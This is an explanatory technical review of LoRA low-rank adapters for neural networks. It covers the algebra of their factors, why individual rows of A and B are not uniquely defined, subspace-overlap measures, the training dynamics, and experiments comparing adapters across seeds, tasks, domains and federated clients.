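# What LoRA adapters learn, and whether it transfers across domains

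## What LoRA is and what it would mean for its factors to transfer

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adapts a large pretrained neural network to a task by training a small addition to its weights. The older approach, full fine-tuning, trains the whole network further on new examples and produces a second model as large as the first. LoRA freezes the original weights. For each weight matrix it adapts, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to the original. Together, these additions form a LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and applied it to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, cutting the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

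An adapter learns from examples of one task (what the model must do, such as judging sentiment) in one domain (the kind of text or image it works on). Whether anything in A and B is still useful, or still means the same thing, for another task or domain is an open research question. It has some practical importance because people share and combine adapters. The Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, hosts hundreds of thousands of them according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), which drew a pool of 958 from it to test whether strangers' adapters are worth merging. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analysed a commercial image-generation service whose users can attach several adapters to one request, and found that more than 99.8% of the possible pairs never occurred together.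 Someone who tries a new pair is relying on each adapter to do roughly what it did before, although nobody has tested the two together.

Transfer also matters to researchers who use adapters to study fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over all the weights, while an adapter concentrates them in a few directions, so Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, describe their adapters as "a measuring instrument". Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, use adapters to test whether fine-tuning adds new capabilities or only brings out those the base model already had. This works only if adapters are a fair substitute for full fine-tuning, which they seem to be within limits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized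 datasets, but that LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. Even so, if the directions in one adapter have no counterpart in others, findings about that adapter apply only to it.

### The frozen matrix and its update

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and much of the model's work consists of multiplying such vectors by weight matrices. Let W be one of these matrices and x the vector it multiplies. The base model computes Wx. With a LoRA adapter the result becomes

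y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where A has r rows and as many columns as x has entries, and B has r columns and as many rows as y has entries. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that the user picks. Training changes A and B and never W, which is why W is called frozen. The update to the matrix is ΔW = (α/r)BA. After training one can add ΔW into W for good, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

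Suppose, as a small example, that x has three entries, the rank is 1 and α is 2. Let A be the row (1, 1, 0) and B the column (0, 0.5, −1). For the input x = (3, 1, 5), Ax is 3 + 1 = 4. Multiplying B by 4 gives (0, 2, −4), and scaling by 2 gives (0, 4, −8), which the layer adds to Wx. For the input (1, −1, 7), Ax is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. A therefore sets how strongly the adapter responds to a given input, and B sets the direction in which the output changes. At rank 1, every change lies along the same line. At rank r there are r such pairs, each a row of A with the matching column of B, and the update is the sum of their contributions. *HiLoRA* (2025) calls each pair a rank-one component and treats it as the basic unit of an adapter.

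The savings come from the shapes. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the matrix that computes attention queries is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adapting all seven large matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes about 42 million numbers. Stored as 32-bit floats these fill 160 mebibytes, which is also the median size of an adapter file for an 8-billion-parameter model in a census of public adapters by Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*

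Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Hu and colleagues drew A from a Gaussian distribution. PEFT, a widely used software library, draws it from a uniform distribution by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *LoRA*. The starting values matter when interpreting the trained factors, because every nonzero entry in B comes from training, whereas A combines its random starting values with the changes made in training. Changes to A have almost no effect on the output while B is close to zero, and they gain influence only as B grows, as Thinking Machines Lab points out.

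The factor α/r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same when the user changes the rank. Because of this factor, A and B alone do not determine the size of the update. With α = 32 and r = 16, the multiplier is 2. A variant called rank-stabilised LoRA uses α/√r instead, which gives a multiplier of 8, so the same two matrices produce an update four times as large.

People now adapt more of a model's matrices than they did when LoRA was introduced. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens through query, key, value and output matrices, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately (through three more matrices in models like Llama). In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices. Thinking Machines Lab later found that adapters on attention alone, at rank 256, did worse than adapters on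 the feed-forward block alone, at rank 128, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. In November 2026, Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models and found a median rank of 16. Of these adapters, 75.4% covered all seven matrices and 9.5% covered only query and value. Early findings about what adapters learn therefore often concern a layout that few people now use.

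### Singular vectors, overlap and sparse autoencoders

The rows of A and columns of B are not the only way to cut an update into pieces, and since many different pairs of A and B give the same product, they are not obviously the right way. Singular value decomposition works from the product itself. It writes any matrix as

ΔW = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order. A rank-r update has at most r singular values above zero. Each comes with an input direction (a column of V, the right singular vector), to which the update responds, and an output direction (a column of U, the left singular vector), along which it writes. The singular value gives the strength of the link between them. In the toy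 case there is a single link, of strength √10 ≈ 3.16, from the input direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 to the output direction (0, 1, −2)/√5.

To compare two adapters, researchers commonly ask how far their directions span the same space. Put r output directions of one update in the columns of U₁, and r of the other in U₂. The subspace overlap is

φ = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / r

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. Those entries are the dot products of every direction in one set with every direction in the other. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. The same formula works for input directions, and Hu and colleagues used a version of it on A.

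Two random r-dimensional subspaces score r/d on average, not 0, where d is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space. If we project d perpendicular unit vectors onto a fixed r-dimensional subspace, the squared lengths of the projections add up to r. Their average is therefore r/d, which is also the expected value for a random direction. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) derives its baseline this way.

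Whether an overlap is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two planes at right angles in three-dimensional space have an overlap of 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for random planes. For rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.004, so an overlap of 0.05 is about thirteen times chance. Overlap also ignores the singular values, so two adapters can share many directions with small singular values but differ in the direction with the largest.

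Interpreting a direction requires another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes this as h ≈ Dz, where D is a matrix with more columns than h has entries and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. An encoder computes z from h, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many coefficients. Researchers then look at the texts on which a coefficient is large and give the matching column a label, such as "legal language". They can then check which labelled columns an adapter's output directions resemble, or which coefficients change when the adapter is switched on.

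The labels need some caution because the columns are only candidates for meaningful directions, and a low training loss does not make them interpretable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A direction can also have a readable label without being faithful to what the model computes, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates these two properties.

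### Three claims about transfer

The claim that an adapter has learned a transferable representation can mean that a factor is reusable, that the adapted model performs well out of domain, or that a direction is stable. These three claims are logically independent and need different experiments.

Factor reuse means using a matrix trained for one task in an adapter for another and training only its partner afresh. The idea has some theoretical support. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports an analysis in which A mainly extracts features and B acts as a task-specific projector. If that is right, freezing the A from a sentiment adapter and training only a new B on legal questions should give a better result than doing the same with an untrained A, or the same result from fewer examples. This comparison is essential because good performance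 with a reused A doesn't by itself show that A learned anything transferable. LoRA-FA, a variant described in the same survey, freezes A at its random starting values, trains only B, and still maintains performance.

Similarity between the A matrices of different adapters is also weak evidence of factor reuse. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) found them highly similar when training runs started from the same random numbers, but barely similar when they started from different ones, even on the same task. Such a finding counts against factor reuse, as would a reused A that performs no better than a random one.

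Out-of-domain performance means that the whole adapted model does well on a kind of input that was absent from the fine-tuning data. A gain over the base model in the new domain is evidence for this, especially if it is close to the gain from an adapter trained in that domain, while no gain or a loss is evidence against it. This is the easiest of the three claims to test, but we learn the least about A and B from it, because the score depends on both the adapter and the base model.

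Whether an adapter transfers also depends heavily on the test. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and then swapped them between articles. With the article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article recovered 82% of the advantage that the article's own adapter had over the base model. When the model instead had to fill in a blank in a sentence from memory, without the article, an adapter from another article recovered 2%, indistinguishable from zero. The adapters' tendency to extract answers from text in the prompt carried over, but the facts did not. Someone who ran only the test with the article in the prompt would have called these adapters highly transferable, which is true of their performance.

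A stable direction keeps its meaning and its effect in another context, whether a new domain or a different adapter. Meaning and effect need separate evidence. If the meaning is the same, the same sort of input should activate the direction in both contexts. If the effect is the same, removing or strengthening the direction should change the model's behaviour in the same way in both, and by more than an equally large edit to some other direction would.

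Kim and colleagues ran a test of effect like this. They trained small models on long mathematical solutions written by larger reasoning models, found a set of output directions that several of the adapters shared, and deleted everything an adapter wrote along them. Reflective words such as "wait" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier rate. The deletion also largely switched off this style of reasoning on benchmarks of grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science, which is the kind of result that supports a stable direction. But in five of the nine combinations of teacher and student model, a control that deleted random directions carrying as much of the update's energy (its squared size) often worked nearly as well. In those cases, the deletion clearly disrupted the behaviour, but the experiment gives little reason to think the behaviour depends on the shared directions in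 particular.

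## What the algebra and the theory say about reading A and B

To read a meaning into one row of A, we need that row to belong to the adapter and not just to one way of writing it down. At rank 2 and above it doesn't, because many pairs of factors produce the same update. Take any invertible r × r matrix R. Then

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and its inverse cancel in the middle. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A changes the numbers in both factors but no output of the model.

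Suppose, leaving aside the scaling constant, that

B = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]], A = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]], R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The first row of A changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −1, 0), and the second column of B from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Both pairs multiply out to the same 3 × 3 matrix, which copies the first two entries of the input and drops the third. For the input (1, 1, 0), the first row of the original A gives 1, so one would conclude that the first component responds to this input. The first row of the new A gives 0. The update adds (1, 1, 0) either way.

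Deleting a component to see what it does is just as ambiguous. In the original pair, deleting the first row of A and the first column of B changes the update by a matrix of size 1, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the new pair, the same deletion makes a change of size √2. With a number t in the upper right corner of R, the size is √(1 + t²), which has no upper limit. Bum Jun Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved more generally that, depending on R, deleting one component can change the update by any amount from the update's smallest nonzero singular value upward. The components stay the same only if R just rescales and reorders them.

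Even rescaling can change measurements made on A and B. Kim took six trained adapters, three of rank 16 for judging sentiment and three of rank 8 for recognising paraphrases, and ranked their components by gradient size, a common measure of importance. He then rescaled the rows of A and adjusted the columns of B to compensate, so no prediction changed. The twelve top-ranked components before and after rescaling had a median overlap of 42% for the sentiment adapters and 33% for the paraphrase adapters. Giving each row and its matching column equal length before measuring restored full agreement, although this doesn't help when R mixes components. Deleting the lowest-ranked quarter of components gave nearly the same accuracy under either ranking (the median difference was 0.34 percentage points for sentiment and zero for paraphrases), so good accuracy after such a deletion is weak evidence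 that a ranking has identified the unimportant components.

### What stays fixed

Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A does not change the product BA, the space spanned by the rows of A or the space spanned by the columns of B. The columns of BR are combinations of the columns of B, and multiplying by R⁻¹ recovers the originals, so both span the same space. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves this in one line using the projection matrix B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, in which R cancels. *GPart* (2026) gives the general rule that anything which changes with R is "a property of the representation, not of the underlying adapter". The cosine similarity between row 3 of one A and row 3 of another is an example. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) compared factors across adapters by subspace overlap because it does not change with R.

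The row space of A can still be larger than the set of input directions the update uses. If the columns of B are linearly dependent, some of what A reads never reaches the output. At the start of training, A spans r random directions, but the update uses none of them because B is zero. It is therefore safer to start the analysis from the product BA than from A alone.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one basis from the product by requiring perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. If the nonzero singular values all differ, only one choice meets these conditions, apart from flipping the signs of an input direction and its output direction together. If some are equal, other choices also work. In the example above, both singular values are 1, so the input directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) could be replaced by (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, or by any other perpendicular pair in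 the same plane.

Exact ties are unlikely in trained adapters, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. The leading singular direction of [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] is (1, 0). Replacing both zeros with 0.01 changes the matrix by about 1% but rotates that direction by 32 degrees. Comparing single singular directions between adapters therefore makes sense only if the gaps between singular values are large relative to the differences between the adapters. Otherwise, one has to compare the spaces spanned by the nearly tied directions.

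Even a unique basis may not be meaningful. SVD produces perpendicular directions, but nothing in training forces meaningful directions to be perpendicular. SVD also treats all input directions alike, although real inputs vary much more along some than along others. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), the best low-rank approximation to a desired change comes from an SVD that weights the change by the covariance of the inputs. The leading directions can then depend on the domain, because input covariance can differ between domains.

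At rank 1, most of these problems disappear. R is a single nonzero number that multiplies the column B and divides the row A, so B and A are ambiguous only in scale and sign. This is one advantage of the rank-1 adapters that some interpretability researchers train.

Training settles on a particular A and B, but plain gradient descent from a Gaussian start is equally likely to reach any rotated version of that pair. If R is a rotation, the starting points A₀ and R⁻¹A₀ are equally likely. When a run from A₀ has factors A and B, a run from R⁻¹A₀ has R⁻¹A and BR at the same step, which give the same update. Adam, the usual optimiser, breaks this symmetry because it rescales the step for each entry separately. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common optimisers treat equivalent pairs of factors differently. Practical training may therefore favour certain bases, but this effect of the optimiser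 is no reason to expect readable rows.

### The first steps of training

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix, which is what full fine-tuning would follow, and let s = α/r. By the chain rule, the gradient is sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. Since B starts at zero, the gradient on A is zero and only B moves. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

B₁ = −ηsG₀A₀ᵀ and A₁ = A₀

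and the update is −ηs²G₀A₀ᵀA₀. Full fine-tuning would have made the change −ηG₀. LoRA's first update is thus the same gradient restricted to the input directions that A₀ happens to read. A changes only in the next step:

A₂ = A₀ + η²s²A₀G₀ᵀG₁

This change is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it is normally much smaller than the change in B. Because G₁ is close to G₀, the change is roughly proportional to A multiplied by G₀ᵀG₀, which stretches each row of A towards the input directions in which the gradient is strongest.

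Adam weakens the argument that A stays near its start. It divides each entry's step by the typical size of that entry's recent gradients, so from the second step on, A can move by roughly the learning rate per step, however small its gradient is. A then stays near its start only to the extent that its starting entries are large relative to these steps. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, PEFT's default draws the starting entries from between −1/64 and 1/64. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an entry needs about 150 steps in the same direction to move by 1/64. Long runs could therefore move A substantially, and only comparisons of trained adapters can show how far it moves.

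In *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, a preprint later published as *LoRA-One*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) analyzed what longer training does in a simple case. The model is a single linear layer, and the correct adapted matrix is W + Δ, where Δ is unknown and has a low rank r*. They proved that the columns of B stay inside the space of the r* output directions of G₀ at every step of gradient descent. This is because the gradient, leaving out the scaling constant, is always (BA − Δ)C, where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, so B can only pick up output directions that Δ already has.

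Their result for A is weaker. If A starts small enough, its leading directions come close to the input directions of G₀ after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input dimension d. Even in the best case, where the nonzero singular values of G₀ are equal, A must start smaller than usual by a factor of d^(3/4), ignoring constants and the size of the gradient. For d = 4,096, that factor is 512. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, found a similar pattern in a two-layer linear model, where an alignment phase precedes convergence and smaller starting values give a lower final error. They assume that Δ has the same singular vectors as the matrix learned in pretraining, which excludes tasks that need entirely new directions.

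The gradient formula has a consequence for domains. At the start, G₀ = −ΔC. Suppose two domains need the same Δ but have different covariances, both invertible. The output directions of the two gradients then span the same space, while the input directions generally do not. In this linear setting, the space that B writes to should carry over between domains better than the space that A learns to read, which is a reason not to assume that A is the part that transfers. (Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't go this far, since they assume inputs that vary equally in all directions.)

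They also used their result to build a method that starts both factors from the leading singular vectors of G₀. On the language model Llama 2 7B at rank 8, it beat ordinary LoRA by 6.9 points on a test of grade-school mathematics and by 5.4 on a programming test. Starting A in directions suited to the task seems to help, but the method also changes the start of B and the optimiser, so the gain can't be attributed to A alone.

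### Whether a random A is enough

Zhu and colleagues argue that the particular directions in A matter little. They too see A as extracting features for B to use, but B can learn to use whatever information a random A preserves. If B is random and frozen instead, the output can change only in r random directions, whatever A learns.

They made this precise for linear regression. Let Δ again be the desired change and C the covariance of the inputs. If A stays fixed at a matrix Q with perpendicular unit rows, or B at a matrix U with perpendicular unit columns, the best partners are

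B* = ΔCQᵀ(QCQᵀ)⁻¹ and A* = UᵀΔ

Here B* depends on the inputs through C because it uses correlations between the features Q keeps and those it drops. If the inputs vary in at most r directions, B can almost always compensate exactly for a random A.

They prove that, with high probability, freezing A gives a loss at least as low as freezing B when the dimensions are much larger than the rank. The theorem doesn't compare either version with ordinary LoRA. If inputs vary equally in all 4,096 directions, a random A of rank 16 captures on average 0.4% of the squared size of Δ, while a trained A could capture all of a rank-16 change. So the case for a random A depends on redundancy in the inputs.

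The theorem is also stated for any Δ and any C, which is too strong. Suppose half of the input directions have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.1, and Δ copies only the low-variance inputs. A random row of A then picks up mostly irrelevant variation. At rank 1 in many dimensions, the best B for a frozen A reduces the squared error by about 0.009, while the best A for a frozen B reduces it by about 0.05. Freezing A is the better choice only if the task depends on inputs that vary enough.

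A frozen random A often does well. On seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English-language understanding, RoBERTa-large averaged 87.2 with ordinary LoRA, 87.4 with a frozen random A and 85.1 with a frozen random B, all at rank 8. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 46.5 with a frozen A at rank 64 and 44.8 with ordinary LoRA at rank 32, which trains about as many parameters. Freezing A did worse on summarising one set of news articles, where BART-large scored 42.9 with a frozen A and 43.8 with both factors trained, using equal numbers of trained parameters. The summarisation score counts words shared with a reference summary.

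Zhu and colleagues also tested a change of domain by fine-tuning an image classifier on one kind of picture, such as cartoons, and testing it on others, such as photographs and sketches. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the unseen domains at rank 8.

| Image collection | Ordinary LoRA | Frozen random A | Frozen random B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 56.4 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| Office-Home | 74.5 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
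| PACS | 75.6 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 20.9 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Freezing A beat freezing B in all four collections but beat ordinary LoRA in only two. Most of its large lead on VLCS comes from one of the three test domains, where ordinary LoRA scored 44.6% and LoRA with a frozen A scored 93.2%. On PACS and TerraIncognita, freezing A also did worse in the training domain, by 2.5 and 7.5 points. A random A may prevent some overfitting, but it can also leave out features that the task needs.

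When a random A does as well as a trained one, the phrase "extracts features" describes only A's place in the computation, not anything it has learned.

### Generalisation bounds and changes of domain

Zhu and colleagues support freezing A with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on the training examples and the expected loss on new ones. With A frozen, the average gap is at most

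√(2σ² ln 2 · q · r · Σd_out / n)

where n is the number of examples, q the number of bits used to store each trained entry, σ a measure of how much the loss varies, and Σd_out the sum of the output dimensions of the adapted matrices. Training both factors replaces d_out with d_in + d_out, which makes the bound √2 times as large for square matrices.

This is an upper limit on the gap, not an estimate of it, and for large models it is very loose. The rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 42 million trained entries. If each is stored at 16 bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 230 million training examples. With fewer examples it rules nothing out, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway.

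Zhu and colleagues' bound applies to an average over random draws of A, but a user trains with only one draw. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025), Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues proved a bound that holds with high probability for a single draw. It grows roughly as √(r/n), so quadrupling the rank doubles it. Their proof is for a frozen random B, but the same bound holds for a frozen random A. Their lower bound, which shows that the generalization gap can't always shrink much faster as n grows, covers only a frozen B. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) improves the rate from √(rd/n) to rd/n, but it assumes that some low-rank update is optimal and that the loss curves upward around that update in every direction.

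All these bounds compare training examples with new examples from the same distribution, so they don't cover a change of domain, which can make an adapter less accurate than the base model. Suppose that the correct change, in every domain, is to add x₁ + x₂ to the output, and that a frozen A of rank 1 reads only x₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation in the training domain is 0.9, the best B is 1.9, because x₁ also helps predict x₂. The adapter reduces the mean squared error from 3.8 to 0.19. In a new domain where the correlation is −0.9, the same adapter has an error of 3.43, compared with 0.2 for the base model. A trained A that read x₁ + x₂ would have been right in both domains.

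Zhang and colleagues proved that, when training starts from the singular vectors of G₀, BA converges to Δ. An adapter that has recovered Δ works in any domain that needs the same Δ. For their proofs, they assumed noiseless labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, the data don't constrain the update there, and inputs from a new domain may well vary along it, as *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* points out.

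A few theorems cover a change of domain, but not for A and B as ordinary training produces them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a simplified transformer whose training tasks all came from a small subspace, and proves that low-rank adapters exist which let it handle tasks from other subspaces. The proof constructs these adapters directly, so it does not show whether training would find them. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a guarantee for models built by adding task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and original weights. Among other conditions, the input pattern that decides the new task must overlap with that of at least one trained task. In *Task Vector Bases* (2025), a similar guarantee depends on how closely the new task's vector resembles those in the combination. Both guarantees apply to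 whole updates, and they can hold even if no single row of A or column of B keeps its meaning in the new domain.

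## Comparing adapters trained from different seeds, tasks and domains

The theory doesn't determine how similar different adapters' A and B matrices are after ordinary training, but researchers can measure this by training several adapters on one base model and comparing their weights. Hu and colleagues made the first such comparisons in 2021, with adapters for the query and value matrices of GPT-3. They applied SVD to each trained A and measured how much the subspaces spanned by the leading singular directions overlapped. When the subspaces had different dimensions, they divided the overlap by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

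Hu and colleagues compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 adapter in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. The adapters' first directions overlapped by more than 0.5, while the average for two random directions in 12,288 dimensions is 0.00008. The later directions overlapped little. Two rank-64 adapters trained from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting values) also shared some leading directions, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix, whereas two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues concluded that the leading directions are the most useful and the others may be mostly noise from training. This would explain why adapters of very low rank did so well. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, rank 1 reached 73.4% and rank 64 73.5%.

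They also compared the update with the frozen matrix W. The size of UᵀWV, where V and U hold the update's input and output directions, measures how strongly W already connects those inputs to those outputs. For a rank-4 query adapter, this was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the four strongest directions of W itself. The update's own size was 6.91, about 21 times 0.32. Hu and colleagues took this to mean that the adapter amplifies features that the base model has learned but doesn't emphasise.

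The factor of 21 is weak evidence for this. Random directions typically give r‖W‖/d, which here is 4 × 61.95 / 12,288 = 0.02, so a random update of the same size would have an amplification factor of about 340. Better evidence is that W connects the adapter's own directions sixteen times as strongly as random directions (about six times at rank 64). But 0.32 is still much smaller than 21.67, so one could equally say that the adapter adds a connection that W almost lacks.

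Hu and colleagues expected that different tasks would amplify very different directions, but in these comparisons they varied only the rank and the seed.

### Why A looks alike across tasks

Researchers who did compare tasks seemed to find the opposite. HydraLoRA, a 2024 method for training on several tasks at once, is based on the observation that A matrices from different tasks are very similar. It trains one A for all tasks and several Bs, and combines the Bs with weights that depend on the input. FedSA-LoRA (2025) applies the same idea to federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train on private data and send only model parameters to a central server. Its clients send A to be averaged and keep B. According to Ban and Ji's *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, the HydraLoRA and FedSA-LoRA papers both attributed the similarity of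 A to knowledge that the tasks share.

A simpler explanation for why the A matrices are more alike than the B matrices is a shared random seed. If every run uses the same seed, all the A matrices start with an overlap of 1, and they tend to stay near their starting values because their early gradients are so small. The B matrices start at zero, so they have no shared initial direction. In that case, the greater similarity of the A matrices mainly shows how little they moved during training.

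Ban and Ji compared rank-8 adapters on the query matrices of LLaMA2-7B. They trained each adapter on either classification or summarisation examples from Dolly-15K, a collection of instructions with written answers. The A matrices were similar only when the adapters shared a seed, whether or not they shared a task. With different seeds, the B matrices were more similar than the A matrices, both within a task and across the two tasks.

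They also compared an adapter at its second training step, when B was no longer zero, with the same adapter at the end of training. A's direction had barely changed, while B's had changed a lot. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2-7B after fine-tuning it on 3,000 English examples from a different dataset.

*What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (Du, He and Feng, 2026) reports a similar control, in which three clients trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-base on different parts of RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. After 200 steps, the overlap between the A matrices was 1.000 with a common start and 0.011 with independent starts, close to the 0.010 (8/768) expected by chance. When the data was divided randomly among the clients, the overlap between the B matrices was 0.199 with a common start and 0.193 with independent starts.

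The overlap in B across seeds fits the theory. Early in training, the columns of B are combinations of the gradient's output directions regardless of A, and clients with the same task have similar gradients. An overlap of 0.193 at rank 8 amounts to about 1.5 shared directions out of eight, so most of B's space still differs between clients.

Comparing the B matrices entry by entry would have missed even this limited similarity. The cosine between two B matrices, each flattened into a vector, fell from 0.22 with a common start to −0.002 with independent starts. Each column of B is paired with a row of A, and with independent starts the third row at one client is unrelated to the third row at another. The columns of the two B matrices can therefore span similar spaces even when no column resembles its counterpart.

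### Averaging A or B across clients

If A stays close to its random starting values, sharing B should be more useful than sharing A. Ban and Ji tested this with eight clients, each with 300 training examples of a different language task, such as recognising paraphrases or restoring punctuation. In each of ten rounds, the clients trained LLaMA2-7B adapters, sent one of the two factors to the server and received the average. Ban and Ji scored every client on all eight tasks with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer. The average score was 66.32 when the clients shared B and 44.30 when they shared A. When the adapters had different ranks, from 8 to 64, the scores were 50.30 and 40.76, respectively.

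The gap probably arises because A hardly changes during training, so averaging it passes almost nothing between clients, and each client's B is trained only on that client's task. Averaging B gives every client a matrix shaped by training on all eight tasks, which should improve its scores on the seven it didn't train on. The gap nearly disappears on each client's own task, where clients scored 82.51 when they shared B, 81.15 when they shared A and 79.67 when they shared nothing. The corresponding scores for Qwen2-7B were 84.30, 83.69 and 82.75.

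The experiment supports the view that B carries most of what training changes. It doesn't show whether B holds knowledge that is useful beyond the tasks it was trained on, because the averaged B had been trained on every task in the test. To find out, one could give the averaged B to a client with a ninth task, let that client train only A, and compare the result with training from an untrained B.

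The experiment also doesn't show that B means anything apart from A. Du and colleagues froze each client's A at different random values and averaged B across the clients. RoBERTa-large's mean score on five language-understanding datasets was 74.6%, compared with 88.5% when clients trained alone. The averaging had mixed columns of B that belonged to unrelated rows of A. In Ban and Ji's method, the clients keep training A, so it can adjust to the averaged B.

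Which factor the tasks share matters much less when one adapter learns several tasks at once. Ban and Ji reversed HydraLoRA's design, using three A matrices and one B. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, LLaMA3-8B averaged 84.81% with a shared B and 84.57% with a shared A. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 89.59% and 89.50%. Ban and Ji also found that a shared A received almost no gradient and that the components of its gradient conflicted more often. But the differences in accuracy are so small that there is little reason to think only one factor holds the knowledge the tasks have in common.

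### Different weights, nearly the same function

Adapters with unrelated weights can still behave alike. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text, to predict the brain activity of people watching the series *Friends* and several films. They trained the same rank-16 adapter from 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs. The weight updates in a pair were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in predicted brain activity had a correlation of 0.934.

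A cosine this low would be expected even if both runs were learning exactly the same change. If both have the same gradient G and A stays at its random start, the first update is roughly G restricted to r random input directions. On average, this keeps a fraction r/d of the squared size of G, while the inner product of two such updates is only (r/d)² times that squared size. Their cosine is therefore about r/d, which is 0.008 for rank 16 in 2,048 dimensions. Ying and colleagues likewise attribute their result to the random A, which changes little in training.

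The agreement grew gradually as the signal passed through the adapted layers. On real inputs, the changes that two adapters made to the output of a single adapted matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.151. For their changes to the hidden states, the similarity was 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen and 0.860 at layer 32, which is the last layer with an adapter and the layer used for the prediction. It then fell to between 0.74 and 0.82 in the frozen layers above.

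The averaging out of unrelated errors in individual layers doesn't explain the results well. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of independent errors to the first layer, and it predicted a cosine of 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but they observed only 0.43 to 0.54. Training may instead constrain only what reaches layer 32, leaving each run free to divide the work between layers differently. Nobody has tested this explanation here, but it would also account for the peak at layer 32.

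The adapters were also close to interchangeable in use. Each had been trained with a readout, a small module that turns hidden states into predicted brain activity. Combining an adapter with another seed's readout lowered the correlation between predicted and real activity by 0.0012 to 0.0024, whereas the adapter had raised it by 0.0356.

*A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices* (Kim, Sasaki and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary LoRA with a variant that computes A and B from W, using linear maps shared across layers. Averaged over eight language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-base scored 83.38 with ordinary LoRA and 83.42 with the variant. For the value matrices, the adapters' subspaces overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the layer and the matrix compared. This is above the chance level of 0.01, but most directions were not shared.

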